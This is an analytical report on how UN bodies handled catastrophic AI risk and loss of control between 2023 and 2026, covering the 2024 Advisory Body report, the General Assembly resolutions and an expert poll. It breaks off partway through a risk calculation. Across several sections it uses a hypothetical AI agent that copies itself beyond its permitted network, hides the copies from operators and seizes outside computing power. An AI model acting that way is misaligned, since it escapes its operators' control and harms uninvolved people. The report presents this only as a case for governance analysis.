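# How the United Nations handled catastrophic AI risk: the 2024 Advisory Body report and the 2025 scientific panel

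## Which UN bodies and documents are involved, and what is meant by catastrophic AI risk?

Between 2023 and 2026 the United Nations (UN) set up two expert groups and a yearly meeting on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Secretary-General António Guterres convened the first group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in October 2023 to advise him. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, and its proposals included a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted both ideas. It founded the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments and other participants together once a year.

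Much of the resulting paper concerns poverty, access to technology and human rights. A smaller part concerns the possibility of AI causing harm on a very large scale, or of people losing control of it.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chat assistants, can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising medical papers, so their makers cannot list every use in advance.

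Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. In misuse, a person intends the harm. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic might ask an AI system how to grow and spread a dangerous virus, and get usable help. The system's own behaviour can also cause harm that no person intends. Suppose a company tells an AI system to manage its computer network and to touch nothing outside it. The system cannot finish the job if someone switches it off, so it copies itself to machines elsewhere and hides the copies from its operators.

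Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A single act against instructions is not enough. If the company's engineers notice the copies and delete them, they have had an accident but are still in control. They have lost control if they cannot find all the copies or the system keeps undoing their corrections, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

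Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The United Nations (2026) published his statement with the Panel's first assessment. Diplomats mostly use other words, and the terms "frontier", "catastrophic" and "loss of control" do not appear in any of the three General Assembly resolutions described below.

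### The sequence from 2023 to 2027

The Advisory Body had a twelve-month mandate from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, and the Secretary-General's office chose them from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body issued an interim report on 21 December 2023, then consulted more than 2,000 people and wrote the final report in under three months. The United Nations announced the final report and its seven recommendations on 19 September 2024 in *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*.

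Three days later, on 22 September, heads of state and government at a summit in New York adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1). In the Compact, they committed to create the Panel and the Dialogue, but left the terms for later.

The UN General Assembly took eleven months to settle those terms, adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August 2025. The resolution gave the Panel's members three-year terms, allowed the Dialogue up to two days a year, and limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026. They published their Preliminary Report less than five months later, on 1 July, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

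The Panel has announced its first comprehensive report for 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York the same year, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation, and its co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. At that review, states may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. The Panel's first members serve until February 2029, so they will still be in office during the review.

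### Who speaks for whom

Members of both expert bodies serve in a personal capacity. A government may have nominated them and a company or university may pay them, but they are not supposed to speak for either, and what they write does not commit any state. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine abstained and voiced "serious reservations" about an expert nominated by Russia who, Ukraine's delegate said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records this.

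The Secretary-General can speak for the UN but cannot commit its member states. Guterres could convene the Advisory Body without a vote by member states because it only advised him, so its 2024 report carried the authority of its 39 experts and of Guterres himself. The Panel has a stronger footing because states created it by resolution and appointed its members, whom Guterres had proposed. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

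Member states speak through their own delegates and very often through blocs. The largest bloc is the Group of 77, which began with 77 members in 1964 and now has 134. Its members are developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, usually jointly with China. The country chairing the group reads out the common position, as Iraq did in August 2025 and Uruguay in February 2026. The group's size explains much of the content of UN texts on AI. If all its members vote together, they exceed the two-thirds majority that the UN Charter requires for the Assembly's most important decisions, and they can block any text.

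Members of the Group of 77 do not always vote together. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed Guterres's list of names for the Panel in a statement that Uruguay delivered. Minutes later, Paraguay voted against the list and Tunisia abstained, though both are members of the group.

### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations to states, and its resolutions are not legally binding on them. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student conferences, explains that the Security Council is the only UN body that can pass binding resolutions. States can also bind themselves by ratifying a treaty, but none of the texts in the sequence above is a treaty or comes from the Security Council.

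The Assembly has firmer powers inside the UN, where it can create bodies, appoint people to them and give the Secretary-General tasks. In resolution 79/325, it "establishes" the Panel and "requests" the Secretary-General to arrange staff support within existing resources, but it only "encourages" voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. The resolution does not require any government or AI developer to pay for the Panel, let its members examine a system, or act on what they find.

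The General Assembly cannot compel states to act, so its weight is political. In *UN System, Explained* (2025), the Better World Campaign, an American group that campaigns for the UN, attributes the Assembly's "political and moral clout" to its universal membership. How a text passes therefore matters a good deal.

The General Assembly adopts about 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote. Delegates negotiate the wording until no state objects strongly enough to request a vote, which any single state can do. News reports tend to overstate what consensus means. When the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024, PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024), an Associated Press story, reported that it had "the support of all 193 U.N. member nations". According to the UN's own guide, however, states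 may let a text through while keeping reservations about parts of it.

In a recorded vote, by contrast, the Assembly publishes how each state voted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows both procedures in use on the morning of 26 August 2025. Resolution 79/325, the AI text, passed without a vote. The United States then demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which passed by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. It made no such demand on the AI text that day, but less than six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The list of members passed by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the other 72 member states recorded no position.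 The consensus of August 2025 showed only that no state objected strongly enough that day to force a vote.

### The two AI resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI before the Advisory Body finished its work, and they are the best guide to what states wanted at that point. The United States led the negotiation of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft of 11 March named 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption, the text had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Lederer (2024), *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*.

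The resolution uses "safe" in a broader sense than its title suggests. It describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible, oriented towards sustainable development, and respectful of human rights and international law. The list does not include people's ability to stop such a system. The resolution does mention human oversight, but its examples are reviews of automated decisions and redress for people harmed by them. These measures could protect someone from being unfairly refused a loan or a benefit, but they would not enable anyone to shut down a system that resists.

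The paragraph on risks lists its concerns in the same order. It begins with setbacks to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN members set for 2030, moves on to wider digital divides, inequality, bias, discrimination, unreliable information and human rights violations, and ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". That last phrase is the closest the resolution comes to catastrophic risk, and it would cover minor fraud as well as an engineered epidemic.

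Some of the measures would still suit a government worried about frontier AI. The Assembly encouraged states to have risks identified and tested before deployment, to let outsiders report vulnerabilities and incidents, and to invest in the physical security of AI systems. It presented these measures as ways to promote AI for development and left each state to decide whether to adopt them.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, went further in her speech than the resolution did. The United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, reports that she noted "the many existential challenges" that AI poses. She then warned that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year of many elections, so "existential" probably meant something like "grave" and had little to do with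 human extinction.

China put forward UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. More than 140 states sponsored it, the United States supported it, and it passed without a vote on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The resolution names eradicating poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. It asks richer countries for money, training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

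China's resolution covers risk in less detail than the earlier American one. It repeats the opening of the American paragraph, about the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI, almost word for word. It then replaces the American list of particular harms with a statement that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges", and drops the references to accidents and malicious actors. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, still told reporters that the international community had to act to reduce the dangers of AI. He called the two resolutions complementary, the American one "more general" and his own focused on capacity-building. He also had a trade dispute in mind. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu used the occasion to attack a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and computer chips.

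Despite the rivalry behind the resolutions, the first numbered paragraph of each opens with the same commitment, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The United States, China and the Group of 77 could all agree to put this aim first.

### The summits that began at Bletchley

On 1 and 2 November 2023, a week after the Advisory Body began work, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on frontier AI. The participants signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The governments there also commissioned a series of scientific reports. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had more than 100 contributing experts and covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UN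 Panel has a wider brief, which includes the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as its risks. Bengio chairs the first project and co-chairs the second, but they answer to different sets of governments.

A count in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a slide presentation by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence that shares its title with the 2024 report, shows how different those sets were. The Advisory Body checked which states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial declaration from the 2024 follow-up summit in Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 states had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others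 Group. The governments that had discussed frontier risk most closely were therefore a small minority in the Assembly, and most of the states that would vote on the Panel and the Dialogue had taken no part in those talks.

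## What did the 2024 report say about catastrophic harm and loss of control?

The 100-page 2024 report by the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence mentions human extinction in one sentence, as a fear voiced by people the body had consulted. It mentions loss of control mainly as something that might eventually justify stronger institutions. It devotes far more text to discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of wealth.

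### The members and their "majority consensus"

The 39 members had very different backgrounds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long funded research on AI as a threat to human survival. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, has documented racist and sexist material in AI training datasets. Zeng Yi works on AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others worked for companies that build frontier AI, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google who co-chaired the body with the former Spanish official Carme Artigas, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer of OpenAI.

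According to a note at the front, the report represents "a majority consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This is a lower standard than consensus in the General Assembly. The report does not record who disagreed about what, so readers cannot tell from it whether Tallinn or Birhane accepted the passage on extinction.

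The members described their debates only in general terms. They wrote of "intense and wide-ranging discussions" and admitted that the report could not reflect every view. In the conclusion they said they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to pursue both. One passage on risk attributes a view to "some Advisory Body members", but it concerns companionship. Those members thought that an AI trained on a person's data could become that person's main go-between with the world, and that this might be a turning point for human beings.

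### What the members wrote about control

The report's plainest statement about control is in paragraph viii of the executive summary, repeated in paragraph 42. It says that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs" or predict its evolution. It adds that decision makers are not held accountable for systems they do not understand, and that the effects are likely to be global. The report uses these points to argue for global governance.

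Controlling an AI system's outputs is narrower than controlling the system itself. A company whose chatbot invents court cases has failed to control the chatbot's outputs, but it can still take the chatbot offline. Loss of control begins when the company can no longer do that. In their sentence, the members give a reason to worry about such a case, but they don't describe it or claim that it is likely.

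The report came closer to these risks in paragraphs 31 to 35, on the pace of development. According to the report, companies are racing to build and deploy AI in a way that "defies traditional regulatory systems". Some experts expected agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, to be deployed in 2025. Leading technical experts also acknowledged that many models remain opaque and that nobody can fully predict or control their outputs.

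The members then discussed accountability rather than agents that resist correction. They argued that people who automate a decision often remain legally responsible for it, but that the means of holding them to account may not develop quickly enough. They feared that fewer and fewer people would answer for the harm as the systems became more powerful. This is a real problem, but it would exist even if every system did exactly what its operators told it to.

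### One sentence on extinction

In paragraph lxiv the members wrote that discussions about AI "often resolve into extremes". They had met people who expected boundless goods from ever-cheaper AI, and others who feared "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote links to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

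The attribution is odd, because co-chair Manyika and at least three other members of the Advisory Body (Murati, Tallinn and Zeng) had signed that statement 16 months earlier. Paragraph lxiv reads as if the Advisory Body had only heard the concern about extinction from others.

In paragraph lxv the members said they did not know which future was more likely. They chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". This wording conflates how soon a harm might come with how good the evidence for it is, though a distant catastrophe could be well supported by evidence. The members did not argue that extinction was distant, or that the evidence for it was poor. In the next paragraph they gave a more practical reason for modest proposals, that international institutions are difficult to build on a larger scale.

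The passage appears again near the end of the report, at paragraphs 190 to 192, without the footnote or the words "grounded in fact". The members wrote in the summary that their calculations "may change" if the risks became more acute, but in the main text they wrote "will change".

The most direct references to loss of control are in the same closing pages, where the members explained why they were not yet recommending an international AI agency. They named "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" as a possible threshold for moving to one. Other possible thresholds were systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. They warned that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. In a footnote elsewhere, they suggested that governments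 and others could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems. The chapter on risk mentions loss of control only as an item in the expert survey they had commissioned.

### Military AI and armed groups

The members were much firmer about weapons. In box 3, on national and international security, they wrote that nobody should automate the decision to kill. They counted 120 member states in favour of a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and urged states to follow up on the call by the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to finish negotiating it by 2026. They also wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and attack targets on its own. The dangers they listed included new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of military AI to armed groups outside state control.

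One recommendation in the box relates to catastrophic misuse. To keep "powerful and potentially autonomous AI systems" away from criminals and terrorists, the members asked states to set up controls over the whole life of such systems, but the only stage they spelled out was the decommissioning of military AI. Careful decommissioning might stop a militia from salvaging an army's old targeting software, but it would not stop a terrorist from renting or downloading a general-purpose model and asking it for help with a pathogen.

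Box 3 also has no successor in the Panel or the Dialogue, which deal only with civilian uses.

### Sorting risks by who may be harmed

The Advisory Body proposed a vulnerability-based approach to AI risk, which starts from the people and things that AI could harm. Many lists of risks start instead from the hazard, with headings such as misuse, accidents and bias. The Advisory Body called a complete list of this kind "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change too quickly.

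The Advisory Body's members argued that a heading such as "risk to safety" describes what might go wrong, but the same failure affects different people in different ways. They thought that if a government asks who is at risk, and where, it can see whom to protect and who should be accountable. In box 5, they applied this approach to children. The resulting agenda was fairly concrete and included research on how AI affects children's development, strict data protection, age-appropriate content, and an assessment of each system's impact on children.

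They also had a political reason, since whoever draws up the list of risks decides whose worries count. Their survey had shown that experts' views varied by region and gender, and they wrote in paragraph 30 that without wide representation, policy agendas could miss the concerns of "portions of humanity".

Box 4 divides the things at risk into four groups:

- Individuals, with their dignity, health and safety, life opportunities and civil rights.
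- Politics and society, which covers discrimination against groups, national and international security, democracy, reliable information, the rule of law, culture and values.
- The economy, which covers concentrated power, technological dependency, unequal opportunities, the underuse and overuse of AI, intellectual property, and the stability of financial systems and critical infrastructure.
- The environment, which has a single entry, on the consumption of energy, water and materials.

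The hazards usually called catastrophic are hard to find in this scheme. "Interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems" is the last example under the physical and mental integrity of individuals, after loneliness, driverless cars and access to health care, so an engineered epidemic would count as a threat to a person's health. Terrorism and the escalation of conflict are under politics and society. "Loss of human autonomy" is among the threats to an individual's dignity, next to surveillance, so "autonomy" most naturally means a person's freedom to run their own life and does not obviously cover an operator's ability to stop a machine.

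### An escaped agent in box 4

Suppose the self-copying agent described in the previous section takes computing power for its copies from a hospital and a payments firm in a poorer country, where few engineers could trace the fault.

Box 4 would help that country's government identify the harm. The category for individuals would include the patients whose treatment is delayed. The category for the economy would include the payments firm, the people who cannot get paid, and the country's dependence on foreign software that nobody at home can repair. The company that lost control of the agent might not notice any of this, because its own network may be running well. A list of technical failures would show that an agent had copied itself without permission, but not that the worst harm had fallen on people who never bought or used it.

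However, the scheme has no entry for what the agent did. The outages at the hospital and the payments firm would probably be in the files of two different ministries, and nothing in box 4 would prompt the government to connect them. Nor would it prompt the government to look at the developer, or at the tests that might have shown beforehand that the agent would copy itself. The members wanted governments to ask who should be accountable in each case, but box 4 lists only what might be harmed.

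Timing is a harder problem, because an approach that starts from harm will tend to detect loss of control late. The copies may sit idle for the first week, when the engineers have their best chance of deleting every one. A search for victims during that week would find none.

The scheme also works less well as the scale grows. If the copies spread until no one can remove them and they bring down power grids on several continents, everyone is at risk, so asking who is at risk no longer helps a government set priorities. Box 4 also has no entry for people not yet born, who would lose a great deal in an extinction. The members mentioned them elsewhere, in a warning against passing risks on to future generations.

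The members could fairly answer some of this criticism by pointing out that they presented the approach as an open-ended framework and its entries as examples, so a government could add the missing ones. They also left the technical assessment of AI to the scientific panel they proposed. But a health or finance ministry working from box 4 alone would not learn that such agents exist.

### What changed after the interim report

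Earlier United Nations documents used stronger language than the 2024 report. In September 2023, before the Advisory Body first met, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, described growing alarm about the risks of new models, "even existential threats". The paper was meant partly to frame the body's agenda. The Advisory Body wrote more openly about catastrophe in its interim report of December 2023 than in its final report nine months later.

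| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Concern that AI "could pose an existential threat to humanity", with a note that people dispute whether and how to assess this | A fear that the members heard in consultations |
| Loss of control | The possibility of "rogue AI escaping control" cannot be ruled out | "Uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI is a possible reason to consider an agency |
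| Weapons of mass destruction | AI models could "lower the barriers for access" | One example under individuals' health and safety in box 4 |
| Acting under uncertainty | Scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis" | A response that waits for a threat may come too late |
| Emergency measures | A shared response capacity with "off-switches", more than 36 months away | Emergency responses are among the functions that AI may later require |

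The final report dropped none of these subjects entirely, but it softened most of them and moved several out of the discussion of risk. Reorganisation may be part of the reason. The interim report covered technical faults, human misuse and people's relations with machines, then "larger safety issues", a category that included both autonomous weapons and existential threats, before turning to vulnerability. The final report cut this survey of hazards to a short paragraph and kept the vulnerability-based approach. Without the category, the sentence on existential threats had no obvious place. The members may have made the cut to make the structure clearer, or because some of them wanted the sentence out. The published text does not settle which.

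The vulnerability list also changed, from six groups to four. The members added organised crime, terrorism and conflict escalation to the examples under security, so the list covered misuse somewhat more than before, but its coverage of loss of control did not increase.

The 2024 report's passage on corporate self-regulation also omits a point about the long term. In the interim report, the members had complained that AI companies largely police themselves, which does not encourage "a long-term view of risk". A reviewer noted in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the members had earlier seemed to welcome industry's "self-regulatory initiatives" and later appeared to take this back. They were more consistent about companies in the 2024 report, where they wrote that compliance "rests on voluntarism" and that competition tempts governments and companies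 to cut corners.

In paragraph 4 of the final report, the members reaffirmed the interim findings on "risks and challenges", so delegates could still quote the Advisory Body's earlier language about an existential threat to humanity.

### Critics on both sides

Seventeen researchers at Oxford and New York University, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had already told the Advisory Body that its interim report underplayed existential risk. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, they objected that the report's sentence on existential threats described the threat as something people were concerned about, called it only a possibility, and added that people disagreed about whether to assess it at all. A reader could conclude that the threat was not serious. According to the researchers, leading AI companies, international leaders and relevant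 experts commonly accept that advanced AI might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

The researchers conceded that experts disagree about the probability, but argued for precaution. The members had themselves written that uncertainty should not lead to paralysis, and the researchers asked them to apply the same reasoning to extinction and to make precaution a guiding principle. The proposed wording came from the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective" measures against serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't specify which measures against an uncontrollable AI system would be cost-effective, and governments could argue about that for years.

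The researchers also wanted states to rehearse AI emergencies, including one in which a system launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres, and to agree in advance how they would respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power. They asked for an expert session on existential risk during the consultations.

Little of this reached the final report. An annex lists three expert sessions on peace and security, two on agriculture and one on faith, but none on extinction or loss of control. Precaution did not become a guiding principle either. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work, pointed out in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the principles were the same as in the interim report. The researchers could claim one small gain, since the members now used the word "extinction" and cited the scientists' statement. But the members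 had also moved the subject out of the risk chapter, which is roughly the opposite of what the researchers had asked for.

The two sides still disagreed about open models. The researchers warned that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. They advised against giving international institutions the task of sharing such models. The members preferred a middle course they called "meaningful openness", and noted that companies often cite safety as a reason for disclosing little. They listed the "limits (if any)" of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI as a possible workshop topic.

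Other critics complain, by contrast, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, for example through biased hiring software or police surveillance. In the interim report, the members had recorded as an open question whether to focus on "present day or potential future harms". In the 2024 report they made a related criticism, that the main international initiatives on AI, including Bletchley, gave too little space to the priorities of some regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. They blamed this on the absence of those regions from the talks.

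Even someone who thinks the danger of extinction is real could agree with this criticism that a small group of mostly rich governments should not set the agenda for everyone. The Oxford and New York researchers had partly answered it by calling for the precautionary principle to cover large-scale harm to vulnerable populations as well as extinction. Governments would then not have to choose between the two in principle, but they would still have to decide how to spend limited money and meeting time.

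The researchers wrote that if the members would not give existential risk more prominence, they could at least acknowledge that some risks call for more caution than others, above all those with outcomes that are extremely severe and hard to remedy. Box 4 makes no such distinction. It lists the underuse of AI, heavy water use and the interaction of AI with nuclear systems as entries of the same kind, without indicating how many people each could harm or whether the damage could be undone.

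## How did the experts polled for the report rate loss of control?

In May 2024 the UN polled 348 experts for the Advisory Body, and loss of control came 13th of 14 areas of harm. About 42 per cent of the experts were concerned or very concerned about it, against 78 per cent for damage to information. The result is limited evidence of how seriously they took the risk, because the organisers asked whether each kind of harm would get worse within 18 months, but not how bad it could become.

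### How the UN ran the poll

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence commissioned the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology to run the poll, which it called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The office collected answers between 13 and 25 May 2024. It invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body's members, including people who had attended the Advisory Body's expert sessions. While the poll was open, it invited more people on the advice of early respondents and regional networks, mostly from regions that AI discussions tend to leave out.

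The respondents came from 68 countries. By nationality, 175 belonged to the Western group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye as well as western Europe. The other 173 were 67 Africans, 63 people from the Asia-Pacific group, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. There were 72 Americans, 16 Indians and 14 Chinese. Both halves had almost the same proportion of women, so gender cannot explain a gap between them. Nationality is an imperfect guide to where people work, since 38 of the non-Western respondents lived in Western countries.

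The experts rated 14 areas of harm, based on the Advisory Body's vulnerability-based list of risks. For each area, they rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that existing or new harms would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". They also rated their concern about AI harms in general, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned.

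### The ranking

The table gives the share of experts who chose one of the top two answers and the average score in each half of the sample. For areas after the first six, each share is the sum of two rounded figures from the report's chart, so it may be off by one percentage point.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
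| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
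| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The poll covered loss of control under "unintended autonomous actions", an item that excluded autonomous weapons. Its two examples were loss of human control over autonomous agents and deceptive or manipulative actions by agents. Among the experts, 16 per cent were very concerned, 26 per cent concerned, 26 per cent somewhat concerned, 18 per cent slightly concerned and 14 per cent not concerned. The average was 3.12, just above the middle of the scale, but the item ranked low, mainly because the experts were more concerned about nearly every other item.

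In paragraph 23, the members briefly reported that fewer than half of the experts were concerned about the two kinds of unintended harm. They added that one in six of those who were very concerned about such harm expected agentic systems to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on AI risk by 2025. That one in six is probably between nine and sixteen people. The members' later remark about agentic systems arriving in 2025 is based on the same few answers.

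### Did poorer regions care less?

Experts from outside the West scored loss of control 0.34 points higher than Western experts did, which is evidence against the idea that poorer regions care less about extreme risk. Only inaccurate information in fields such as medicine had a larger gap, at 0.35. Western experts ranked loss of control last of the 14 areas.

The average score for loss of control was 3.32 among Africans, 3.33 among Latin Americans and 3.31 in the Asia-Pacific group. Only the 13 Eastern Europeans, at 2.85, scored it lower than the Western group. The Asia-Pacific figure is the most striking because experts from that region were less concerned than the whole sample about 10 of the 14 areas, but exceeded the average most on loss of control.

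The gap between Western and non-Western experts was smaller on inequality (0.08) and discrimination (0.20). The non-Western regions also differed among themselves on discrimination. Africans averaged 4.24 and Latin Americans 4.17, while the Asia-Pacific average of 3.74 was slightly below the Western one.

Some of the gap on loss of control may come from non-Western experts giving higher scores in general. They scored 12 of the 14 areas higher than Western experts did, by an average of 0.13 across the whole list. Chance could also play a part. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that a gap of 0.34 would arise by chance in about one in 80 random samples, and comparing 14 areas makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap.

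The published results do not explain the gap. The three areas with the largest gaps were loss of control, inaccurate information, and the use of AI by companies in ways that harm customers. In all three, people suffer because a product they depend on works badly or works against them. An expert in a country that imports most of its AI has good reason to worry about that without thinking about extinction. The poll is therefore evidence against the belief that poorer regions are indifferent to loss of control, but it does not show that they worry more about catastrophe. "Non-Western" also doesn't mean "poor", since the UN's Asia-Pacific group includes Japan and Singapore.

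Women gave higher scores than men in all 14 areas. On loss of control, women averaged 3.26 and men 3.01, a smaller gap than in most other areas. The largest gaps were on human rights violations (0.63) and discrimination (0.60), and the gap on inequality was 0.33. The 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI rated loss of control only 0.08 lower than everyone else.

### How much the ranking can tell us

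The United Nations promoted the Pulse Check as the "most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise" of its kind. Its geographical spread was a strength, and the members could fairly call the sample balanced in that sense, but it was not balanced by field of expertise or opinion. The office recruited through its own networks, and its account of the method omits the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. None of the Advisory Body's expert sessions had dealt with loss of control, so specialists in that subject also had one less way onto the invitation list.

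Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' answers to nearly the same question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among 1,321 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent and the average 16.2 per cent. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, but the difference may also reflect the organisers' slight change to the wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

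The 18-month horizon favored low ratings for loss of control in particular. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were, but broadly agreed that the general-purpose systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause them. An expert who expected a disaster in the 2030s could therefore honestly have answered "not concerned" in May 2024. The period ended in November 2025, so the actions of AI agents in 2026 neither confirm nor refute the ratings.

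The question was also about growth in harm, so an expert who thought mass surveillance was already very harmful but unlikely to change had no reason to give it a high score.

None of the 14 items was specifically about catastrophe. Catastrophic misuse fell under "malicious use by non-state actors", which gave crime and terrorism as examples. Experts worried about phone scams and experts worried about an engineered epidemic could both have ticked "very concerned", so the 72 per cent for that item does not measure fear of catastrophic misuse either.

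The members wrote that managing risk "requires going beyond listing or prioritizing risks", and they did not claim that the ranking showed which risks mattered most.

### Why a rare disaster ranks low

Suppose an expert is considering two harms. The first is bad medical advice from AI systems. She is 90 per cent sure that this harm will increase substantially within 18 months, and thinks the increase would kill 10,000 people. The second is a loss of control that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

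For the chance of the second, she takes a figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030. Spread evenly over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, that is about a third of one per cent for any 18 months. The figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe, so it is probably too high for loss of control alone.

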